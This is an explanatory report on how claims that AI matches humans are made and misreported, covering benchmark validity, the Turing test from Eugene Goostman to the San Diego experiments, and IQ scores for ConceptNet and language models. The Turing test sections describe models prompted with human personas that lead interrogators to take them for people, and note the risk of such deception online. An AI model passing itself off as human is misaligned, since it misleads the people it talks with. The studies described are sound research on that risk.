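# Headline claims that AI matches humans: how they were made, misreported and corrected, 2013 to 2026

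## What does it mean to say that an AI has reached human level?

A human-level claim is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system equals or beats people at a task, at a test or in general. Universities and companies have made many such claims since the early 2010s, including that a chatbot passed the Turing test in 2014, that a language model outscored most candidates at the American bar exam, and that a program has the IQ of a small child. Some of these claims held up and others didn't, and occasionally a report understated what the system could do. To judge a claim, readers first need to know what the speaker meant by "human level", which has at least five common meanings.

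Comparing AI with people is reasonable. A score of 10 per cent on an unfamiliar test could be poor or remarkable, and a human score on the same test helps to show which. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument. It is guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on methods for testing AI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says in a 2026 research note that comparison with people also helps to predict performance on entirely new tasks, but warns that many tests built around human ability stop being useful once models get very good.

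### Five meanings of one phrase

The oldest meaning of "human level" is that a machine can be mistaken for a person. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell whether a human or a machine is replying. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) objects that in practice the game often shows how easy it is to fool people. A pass is decent evidence that a machine can imitate a person in conversation, but very little evidence that it can, for example, draft a contract.

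Matching an average human score is an exact standard only if the claim specifies whose scores are averaged. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a system about as versatile as a person.) *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's written English only with that of people fluent in English. The choice of group can greatly change the result. A translation program could beat the median secondary-school graduate at Finnish, because that person knows none, and still do worse than nearly everyone who speaks it.

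*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest possible reference group, everyone alive. It gives each question a level, L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. With a base B of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested the world's population, so the researchers use a language model to extrapolate from the results of people who took school surveys and reasoning tests. The scale states its reference group clearly, but its accuracy depends on that extrapolation.

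Claims about experts need to distinguish competent people from outstanding ones. Morris and colleagues call a system "competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" only if it outperforms every human. In chess, a match against the champion gives some evidence of superhuman performance. Most fields have no champion, and the top scorer in a sample is a poor substitute because, as Burnell and colleagues caution, no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. Even a win over a champion can mislead. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks how to judge a chess program that could defeat a world champion and then lose to an amateur.

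In the most demanding sense, an AI reaches human level when it can do a whole job. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tests rarely measure this directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests for language models and found that fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

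A system can reach human level in one of these senses and not in the others. Chess engines, for example, beat every human but cannot hold a conversation. Some researchers also require breadth. Morris and colleagues assign a level to a whole system only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues assess ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and treat a score below the human median in any of them as a significant weakness.

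### How a test produces a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. They are usually interested in a wider ability, such as reasoning, rather than the tasks themselves. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A driving theory test, for example, measures driving ability only in part, because a learner can get full marks and still be unable to park. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4 per cent of the papers they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity for their own benchmark.

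A test that is valid for people is not automatically valid for other test-takers. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it cannot read, although dogs plainly have some intelligence. A test can also overstate a machine's ability. A person who can recite a statute has usually learned to apply it, but an examiner who assumes the same of a program may be wrong.

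Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. A model can then score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Outsiders often cannot check for contamination, because developers can keep their training data secret. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk.

A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people under stated conditions, used to judge a system's score. In a like-for-like comparison, the people and the system face the same tasks, conditions and scoring. According to Burnell and colleagues, this means giving both identical instructions, the same answer format and access to the same tools.

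A percentile is the share of a stated group that scored below a given result, so a seven-year-old at the 90th percentile for height is taller than 90% of children that age. The norm group is the population whose scores are used to convert a raw test result into a percentile or an IQ. The same seven-year-old would be short in a norm group of ten-year-olds.

The harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory and how much of its earlier work it can still access. Burnell and colleagues compare giving a model a harness to giving a person a calculator, which improves the person's sums, though it is debatable whether it makes them more intelligent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) says that anyone testing a system that acts over many steps is always measuring "the harness and the model working together".

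Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing power and repeated attempts. Without enough of it, a model may fail a task it can do. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. In a later study, *More compute, more capability* (2026), the institute found that raising the computing budget alone from 1 million to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. But on a health benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. If performance is still rising when testers stop the run, the score is a lower bound of what the model can do.

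How repeated attempts are counted matters just as much. A system that solves a certain task three times in four will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³), but will succeed on all three only about 42 per cent of the time (0.75³). Anthropic recommends the "at least once" rule where one good answer is enough and the "every time" rule where customers need consistency. A reader who sees 98 per cent without the rule cannot work out that the system succeeds on 75 per cent of single attempts. Too much tuning can also inflate a score. NAAIMES lists adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final result among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

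### From the test to the headline

The people who run a test can know nearly everything about it, including each question, each answer, the settings and the failed runs. Readers first see the result in a research paper or a system card (a company's account of its tests of a new model), which leaves out much of this detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic detail that another team would need to repeat the test. That figure could overstate what the original documents leave out, because some detail may have been lost on the way into the public repository that the study drew on. For 98.2 per cent of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the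 same thing, their figures differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none. Margins of error are scarce in research papers too. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0 per cent of the papers they reviewed. Only 32.4 per cent compared results with a human baseline, so a claim of "better than humans" based on the remaining papers needs human results from another source.

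A paper's wording can become more promotional before a press officer sees it. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of about 2.4 million abstracts from US-funded biomedical research between 1985 and 2020, which found significant growth in the use of 139 promotional adjectives. AI research may differ from biomedicine, but the abstract is the part of a paper that most outsiders read.

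A press release has to interest people who will never open the paper. It usually has room for one score and one comparison, so it tends to leave out the harness, the number of attempts and the make-up of the human group. News stories then tend to replace the benchmark's name with the ability it was named for, so "a reading comprehension benchmark" becomes "reading". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), calls such a name a "wishful mnemonic" because it records what the benchmark's makers hoped to test. She argues that beating people on the benchmark is different from beating them at the ability.

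A claim that AI matches humans often reaches decision-makers as a single sentence, without the date or the version of the model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes what information each group sees. Buyers get scores from public rankings and news coverage, and use them as stand-ins for qualities they cannot judge directly. Investors and other funders weigh scores together with sales, incidents and the tone of the press. Regulators can read technical reports and audits, but they cannot observe a system's capabilities directly and act partly on media coverage. This description is a framework for a simulation, and it does not measure how much real officials rely on headlines.

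Most people who make, report or criticise these claims gain more from a strong headline than a weak one. Dave and colleagues describe investment going to high scorers, which gives laboratories a reason to lead with their best results. University press offices want coverage for their researchers, and newsrooms want readers. Critics benefit too, because a bold claim is easier to rebut than a careful one, and "AI fails simple test" is also a strong headline. None of this requires anyone to lie. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), which treats researchers themselves as a main source of AI hype, defines hype as claims without empirical or rigorous theoretical support, and a sincere person can make such claims. It is also normal for a writer to cut one qualification for length and trust that the previous writer kept the important ones.

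### Three kinds of fault

Suppose a company gives its new system a 100-question written test for apprentice gardeners. The system gets 85 right. Forty first-year apprentices, working under the same conditions, average 80.

Now suppose that 40 of the questions and their answers had been on a public website and were in the training data. The system got all 40 right, but only 45 of the other 60, or 75 per cent. If the apprentices found both sets equally hard, they did better than the system on those 60. This is a measurement fault, because the score does not accurately measure what the test was meant to capture. Using only questions that were not in the training data would correct it.

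Suppose instead that nothing leaked and the 85 is sound, and that the company concludes that its system gardens as well as an apprentice, though it has never held a pair of shears. This is an inference fault, where the score is right but does not support the claim. A subtler inference fault can arise even when the claim is only about answering questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The system's score on the benchmark's own questions is exactly 85. Its score on all similar questions has to be estimated from a sample of only 100, so the usual 95 per cent margin runs from about 78 to 92, and the five-point lead over the apprentices may be partly due to which questions the examiners happened to pick.

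Finally, suppose the company claims only that its system outscored forty first-year apprentices on one written test, with the margin stated, and a newspaper prints "AI now better than gardeners". The company's claim was sound, but the newspaper dropped its qualifications, so the fault is in the reporting. Anyone can correct it from the original document without rerunning the test.

Real cases can combine these faults, and each fault can also make a machine look worse than it is. A harness that cut off every answer after ten words would have lowered the score of 85. A critic could take a fair score on the written test as proof that the system will never be useful in a garden. A newspaper could report that the system "failed" without mentioning that the company had tested an early version with no access to a plant encyclopaedia, while the apprentices could consult one.

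## When did a machine first pass the Turing test?

The best-supported answer is March 2025. That month, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego reported that people who chatted with a human and a language model side by side usually mistook the model for the human. The better-known answer is June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Reading's organisers used a much lower pass mark, taken from a forecast Alan Turing had made about the test.

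### A forecast becomes a pass mark

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the original game. Suppose interrogators take the man for the woman in four games out of ten. A machine does as well as the man if they take it for the human equally often. Jack Copeland, a philosopher who edited Turing's papers, reads the man-and-woman game as part of the scoring.

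Later in the paper, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. He described beliefs of this kind as conjectures, and he did not say that a machine at that level would have passed the test.

The 30 per cent pass mark comes from Turing's 1950 forecast that, by about 2000, interrogators would be right at most 70 per cent of the time, and therefore wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) call treating this forecast as a pass mark a misinterpretation. They also point out that in 1952 Turing expected a machine to need "at least 100 years" to pass. Unless he had changed his mind in those two years, the level he forecast for about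 2000 cannot have been a pass.

Most researchers who run the test today use 50 per cent as the pass mark, the rate expected if an interrogator choosing between two partners is guessing. This is close to Turing's own criterion. When Temtsin and colleagues ran the man-and-woman game at a New Zealand university, 16 of 37 interrogators (43 per cent) identified the man, which is not statistically different from guessing.

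### Thirty judges at the Royal Society

The University of Reading announced in a press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had convinced 33 per cent of 30 judges that it was human at an event in London the day before. The university presented it as a settled rule that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute keyboard conversations. Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor at Reading, was "proud to declare that Alan Turing's Test was passed for the first time".

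Each judge played five rounds. In each round the judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a hidden human and one of five hidden programs at the same time, so neither conversation had the judge's full attention. Half of the 300 conversations mentioned in the release were with humans, and Eugene took part in only 30. Ten judges took it for a human. With nine, the result would have been exactly 30 per cent, one judge short of the "more than 30%" needed for the milestone.

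Critics pointed out within days that the same figure means 20 of the 30 judges were not fooled. The release also omits how often the judges recognised the real humans as human, so it gives no human baseline for Eugene's score.

Eugene's developers gave it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said in the release that the boy's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". According to Temtsin and colleagues, Copeland argued at the time that the character may have made judges more tolerant. A judge would expect vague or ungrammatical replies from a boy writing in a foreign language, but would find them suspicious from an educated adult. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has, it suggested a number between two and four.

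Warwick defended the claim in the release itself, saying that the event had involved more simultaneous comparisons than any earlier contest, that an independent adjudicator had verified it, and that the judges could ask about anything. The last point was an improvement on some earlier contests. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that began in 1991, at first confined each conversation to one topic. But all three points concern how fairly the organisers ran the contest, not whether it had the right pass mark. The claim contains an inference fault because, even if ten judges did take Eugene for a human, that does not amount to passing Turing's test.

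The university also started a reporting error by calling Eugene a "supercomputer" in its release. The word suggested that a powerful new machine had achieved the result, but Eugene was a chatbot whose development had begun in 2001. According to a note at the foot of the release, the university has since changed the description to a computer programme.

### What ten out of thirty can show

Thirty judges are a small sample. If ten of them take a program for a human, the 95 per cent interval for the proportion of similar judges it would fool runs from about 19 to 51 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a program that fools anywhere from one judge in five to half of them.

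Entering several programs makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose all five had a true rate of 25 per cent, too low to deserve a pass even by Reading's rule. Each would still have about a 20 per cent chance of convincing ten or more of 30 judges. The chance that all five fall short is 0.80 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, so at least one would pass about two times in three. With a true rate of 20 per cent, the chance that at least one passes is still about 27 per cent. These calculations treat the five results as independent, which is only roughly true because the same people judged all five programs.

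Eugene may well have been the best of the five, but an organiser who picks a winner and reports its score from the same contest will tend to report too high a figure. The usual remedy is to test the winner again with new judges.

### The San Diego experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, researchers in San Diego, ran Turing tests over several years. Their first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ran on a public website where each visitor chatted with one partner for up to five minutes and then said whether it was human. They tried 45 combinations of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models with different settings and prompts (the instructions that tell a model how to behave). After exclusions, they analysed 4,730 conversations. Visitors took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7 per cent of 855 conversations with the best prompt, and in 6 per cent of 18 conversations with the worst. They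 judged real people to be human only 66 per cent of the time.

The study also included ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows fixed rules to imitate a psychotherapist. If judges cannot tell even ELIZA from a person, they are probably not paying attention, and a modern model's success against them means little. ELIZA's rate was 22 per cent, slightly above that of the best GPT-3.5 prompt, and *The Independent* ran the headline "ChatGPT beaten by 1960s computer program in Turing test study". That was true of GPT-3.5, but GPT-4's rate with its best prompt was more than double ELIZA's.

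In their next study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen adapted the winning prompt and tested it in a controlled experiment with 500 paid participants. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because 54 per cent is not significantly different from chance. But it is significantly lower than 67 per cent, so the interrogators as a group perceived some difference between GPT-4 and people.

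This ambiguity comes from giving each judge only one partner. A judge may tend to call everyone human, or everyone a machine, and either habit changes the machine's rate however well it imitates a person. Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) therefore returned to Turing's three-party arrangement. Each interrogator questioned a human and a machine side by side on a split screen, and after five minutes had to decide which was the human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, played 1,023 games. When the models were instructed to play a particular character, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent. They picked ELIZA in 23 per cent.

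In this design the judge can choose only one partner as the human, so a trusting judge does not help the machine, because that judge trusts the human just as much. Guessing would give the machine 50 per cent. If Reading's judges had faced the same forced choice, its 33 per cent would have been evidence of failure, because it would have shown that judges could usually find the human. At 73 per cent, the judges evidently noticed some difference between the two partners but usually drew the wrong conclusion from it.

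GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games (73 per cent), which luck cannot plausibly explain, since coin tosses would produce a result that extreme less than once in a billion attempts. Jones and Bergen had picked the two best models and the character they played after trying seven models and five prompts in an exploratory study. But the 73 per cent comes from new games played after that choice, and the win rate was similar in both groups of participants (69 per cent among undergraduates and 76 per cent on Prolific).

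The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 with a new experiment and a more careful title, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). In the new experiment, Jones and Bergen extended the conversations to 15 minutes and used GPT-5 with the same character, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before and still picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games.

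The table compares these results with Reading's. The margins are 95 per cent intervals. The researchers reported the one for 2024, and the others are calculated from the number of games.

| Test | Machine | Judge's partners | Games | Judged human | Margin | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, 2014 | Eugene Goostman | Human and machine | 30 | 33% | 19–51% | Not tested |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | One | 855 | 50% | 46–53% | 22% |
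| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-4 | One | About 100 | 54% | 44–63% | 22% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | GPT-4.5 with character | Human and machine | 254 | 73% | 67–78% | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | GPT-4.5 without character | Human and machine | 141 | 36% | 28–44% | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 (15 minutes) | GPT-5 with character | Human and machine | 150 | 59% | 51–67% | 17% |

### The character in the prompt

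Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time when its prompt gave it a character to play, and 36 per cent of the time when it didn't. Both prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The longer one also asked it to play an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. The 2024 study used a similar character. Temtsin and colleagues noted that it strongly resembled Eugene Goostman, and suggested that the resemblance could explain the pass. Both characters give a machine an excuse for short answers and gaps in its knowledge.

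Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a language model without any would say that it was a language model. They add that stylistic tricks might keep a machine from looking artificial, but cannot by themselves make it look more human than the real person it is compared with. The first argument is sound, and it is fair to test a model with a good prompt as long as the claim mentions the prompt. The second is weaker because nobody had asked the human witnesses to play a character. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

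UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), handled this well, listing among its key points, above the main text, that performance "dropped sharply" without the character. But it wrongly calls the study the first to test language models rigorously with Turing's method. The paper cites earlier three-party tests in which people detected older models more than 90 per cent of the time.

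Some coverage was less accurate. *AI Shatters 76-Year-Old Benchmark*, on the technology site Techstrong.ai, reported that AI had "officially" breached a benchmark that had stood "unchallenged for more than seven decades", and that models can "flawlessly imitate human behavior" in brief interactions. No organization has the authority to make a pass official. Programs had challenged the benchmark since at least the first Loebner Prize, and GPT-4.5 failed to fool the interrogator in more than a quarter of its games.

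### Objections and repeat tests

In the New Zealand study, one of those earlier three-party tests, Temtsin and colleagues ran the man-and-woman game and also 37 games between a person and GPT-4-Turbo, with no time limit. All but one of the interrogators identified the machine, after about 14 minutes on average. The researchers argue that the five-minute limit in other studies discouraged interrogators from probing further. Their own data give this little support, since they found no link between the length of a game and a correct answer, although a link would have been hard to detect with 36 of 37 interrogators right. San Diego's 15-minute games also count against it. The model and its prompt are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an older system, and the researchers had told it to write in formal language. In San Diego, another older model, GPT-4o, was given no persona and won only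 21 per cent of its games.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) raise other objections to the San Diego design in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. Participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness over eight rounds, which could have confused them. They earned nothing extra for a correct answer, and about a quarter of them failed to identify ELIZA as a machine. In this view, a machine being judged human more often than real people is a sign of a faulty experiment, because the best possible imitation should score 50 per cent.

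To show that conditions matter, Rahimov and colleagues ran two versions of the test with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks. In the simple version, each person chatted with one partner for two minutes for a flat fee. In the stricter one, the tester had five minutes with a human and a machine, and both the tester and the human earned a bonus if the tester correctly identified the machine. The same language model passed the first version and failed the second. The two versions differed in time, number of partners and payment, so the change in result can't be attributed to any one of them. Payment may still matter, and Jones and Bergen list incentives among the things still to test.

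Their explanation for the 73 per cent is that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger. An interrogator compares each partner with a mental picture of a typical human and a typical AI, and a machine can fit the picture of a human better than a shy or distracted person does. This is plausible, and it limits the result, because the same model with the same prompt may get a different score when people's picture of AI changes.

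The most surprising repeat of the test was in Finland. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail there, because Finnish makes up a small share of the text that models learn from and its everyday spoken form differs markedly from the written one. They let the model write its own prompt from the same description of the experiment that the human players received. Judges could ask as many questions as they liked, and saw a human's answer and the model's side by side. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided.

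With so few games, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, so this is weak evidence that judges cannot tell the difference at all. A small study also makes it easier to pass under the usual criterion, which requires only that the result not differ significantly from chance. The self-written prompt is more informative. When the San Diego results came out, Bergen had suggested that models might be unable to work out for themselves what would make them seem human. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could. The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish, which the model had used, as a sign of a human.

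Machines have done less well in other formats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people held group discussions with each other and with several language models, some of them small, and told humans from machines with 72 per cent accuracy. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that talk aloud, and none passed. Even when a synthetic voice read dialogue that closely resembled real conversation, listeners took it for human less often than they did a recording of real people.

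### What a pass measures

A machine can pass a Turing test because its judges miss detectable differences between its answers and a person's. For *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected written answers to questions about short stories from people and from GPT models, and asked more than 3,800 people to tell them apart in pairs. With GPT-5's answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing when asked to find the human answer, and somewhat better when asked to find the machine's. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation, typing errors and length separated the two kinds of answer with 92.5 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than the people were. The study used single written answers, not conversations.

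Turing himself argued for treating a pass as a sign of intelligence. An interrogator can ask about almost anything, from sonnets to chess, so a machine that answers as well as a person would need wide abilities. He also accepted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still fail because it does not resemble a person, for instance by being too fast and accurate at arithmetic.

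Few interrogators ask the questions he had in mind. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute San Diego games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by mentioning style, such as a typing error. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something that any AI would know.

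The scores do not follow ability either. GPT-4o can write working computer code and ELIZA cannot, but without a character to play, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 scored twice as high with one prompt as with the other, though it was equally capable with both. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a system seems. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what the results show. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes people who think that language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, people who accept that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed. The experiments count against the third group, at least for text conversations of 5 to 15 minutes with untrained judges. They cannot settle the dispute between the first two groups, because it depends on what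 one means by intelligence.

A pass is evidence that a language model, given a suitable prompt, can convince many people in a short text chat that it is a person. Jones and Bergen argued in 2024 that such experiments probably understate the risk of deception, because participants know they may be talking to a machine and are trying to catch it, while people chatting online often don't suspect one. Familiarity with the technology gives little protection. People who knew more about language models were better at detecting them in the 2023 study, but not in the later controlled experiments. Shared background may help a little. The San Diego undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus slang and places to have lunch, did better than the Prolific group, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 74 of 107 games.

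## Can a machine have an IQ?

A machine can get a score on an IQ test, but nobody has shown that the score means the same for a machine as for a person. IQ tests look more objective than Turing tests because the questions have right answers and psychologists have already given the best-known tests to large samples of people. In 2013 an American university announced, based on one such test, that a program was as smart as a four-year-old. In September 2026 two language models answered every question on a Mensa Norway puzzle test, and a website that tracks such results put their IQ at 151.

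### How a raw score becomes an IQ

An IQ is a person's position within a norm group, usually people of the same age, rather than an amount of intelligence. Psychologists calculate the group's average score, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the scores spread. They then convert a person's raw score X into z = (X − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations above or below average, and calculate IQ = 100 + 15z. If five-year-olds average 20 points with a standard deviation of 4, a child with 24 points has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115, higher than about 84 per cent of the age group. In an older group that averages 28 points with the same standard deviation, a child with 24 points would have an IQ of 85.

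Most full intelligence tests combine several subtests. One number can summarise them because people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others. A child who knows many words can usually explain why people shake hands, so psychologists can use the total to predict how the child will do on tasks outside the test. The formula produces a score even when the test-taker does not fit this pattern.

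Suppose a program takes three verbal subtests from one of the Wechsler tests, which American schools commonly use. Each subtest has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The program scores 16 on Vocabulary, better than about 98 per cent of children, 10 on Information (general knowledge), and 4 on Comprehension (mostly "why" questions), better than only about 2 per cent. A child who scores 10 on all three has the same total of 30, so both get a verbal IQ of 100. "Average" describes the child fairly, but it greatly understates the program's vocabulary and greatly overstates its ability to explain.

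### ConceptNet 4 and the four-year-old

Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC) found a milder version of this pattern in a real program, ConceptNet 4, which was an MIT database of everyday facts collected from web users. It stored each fact as two concepts joined by one of about twenty relations, as in "fawn IsA deer". To measure its common sense, the UIC team began with 75 questions they had written in the style of a Wechsler test for young children. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2012) reported in *An Approach to Evaluate AI Commonsense Reasoning Systems* that ConceptNet earned between 42 and 68 per cent of the available points, depending on the subtest. They gave no IQ because they had no data on how children would answer the same questions. They also warned that the scores might be too high, since they had written both the questions and the method for answering them.

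The team then obtained the real test, the third edition of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence. They used the five verbal subtests of its 14 and left out the drawing, puzzle and memory tasks. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) gives the full account.

A psychologist normally asks a child the questions in person. ConceptNet could not handle them in that form, so the researchers wrote nearly 500 lines of code to translate them. The real questions are secret, so the published examples are ones the team made up. The code classified "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?" as a "why" question, reduced the rest to the concepts "put sunscreen" and "summer", and searched for the most strongly associated fact that could answer a "why" question. It returned "UsedFor box". Small choices in the code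 could change the answers. "Why do people shake hands?" produced sensible answers such as "meet friend" when the code passed on only the phrase "shake hand", but "epileptic fit" when it also passed on the separate words. The researchers developed these rules on their own questions before using the real ones. Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers with the test's scoring guide.

| Subtest | Example in the same style | Points | Scaled score at age 4 (average 10) |
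|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 20 | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ...? | 24 | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 20 | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 3 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 2 | 7 |

ConceptNet's scores on the three standard subtests, Information, Word Reasoning and Vocabulary, add up to 30, which gave it a verbal IQ of 100. But the test's rules let the examiner replace one of those three with another verbal subtest. ConceptNet's three best subtests would put it at the 79th percentile, an IQ of about 112, and its three worst would put it at the 21st, an IQ of about 88. The choice should matter much less for a typical child, whose scores are more even.

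The program's IQ also depended on the age that Ohlsson and colleagues chose for it. They scored the same answers as if the program were four, five, six or seven years old, and its IQ was 100 at four, 88 at five and 72 at seven. "As smart as a four-year-old" therefore means that its score was average for a four-year-old. Children that young earn few points on the harder subtests, so two points on Comprehension put ConceptNet only one standard deviation below the average for that age.

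The program made mistakes that a child would not. One question described a lion with three clues, ending with "this is a big yellowish-brown cat", and the program's five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Its scores could also change abruptly. An update that added about 5 per cent more concepts to the database lowered its Similarities score from 19, the highest possible mark, to 13.

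UIC announced the result before a conference in July 2013 under the headline *Computer smart as a 4-year-old*. In the release, Robert Sloan, the head of computer science and a co-author of the study, warned that if a child's scores varied this much, "it might be a symptom that something was wrong", and that ConceptNet had done "dramatically worse than average" on the "why" questions. After the conference, the university published almost the same text under the opposite headline, *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*, but still said in the second sentence that the system was about as smart as the average four-year-old.

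Neither headline follows from the results. ConceptNet was above the four-year-old average on two subtests, at the average on one and below it on two. The comparison came from the researchers rather than the press office. They had titled their 2013 conference paper "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System", which is accurate about the score but misleading about the program. By 2015 the team had chosen a more neutral title and stated in the abstract that the results did not show that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities.

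Within days of the first release, Gizmodo's rebuttal, *No, we didn't just create an AI*, called ConceptNet "a glorified calculator" and objected that it had no body and no self-awareness. Those objections would apply to any program, whatever its score. The uneven scores, which the article quoted from the release, were the stronger argument.

Other programs got "IQ" results from tests without proper norms. Ohlsson and colleagues describe a 2015 system from Microsoft researchers that answered multiple-choice questions from popular quiz books, covering word meanings and analogies. On average it did at least as well as 200 people recruited online. That result supports a comparison with those people, but it doesn't establish an IQ. A 2003 program could answer only three types of non-verbal question, yet it scored at or slightly above 100 on nine of 12 "IQ tests" from books and websites. Such scores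 are possible because, as *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains, developers who know what kinds of question a test contains can work out the solution themselves and write it into the program.

### From 64 to 151 on the Mensa Norway test

Today's language models are not written to solve one kind of puzzle, so their scores are harder to dismiss. The best-known scores come from TrackingAI, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. It uses Mensa Norway's public test, which has 35 puzzles that each ask for the missing shape in a pattern. In early 2024 models often misread the pictures, so Lott described each puzzle in words. He wrote in *AIs ranked by IQ* that he wanted a smart blind person to be able to draw the puzzle from his description. With these descriptions, ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts.

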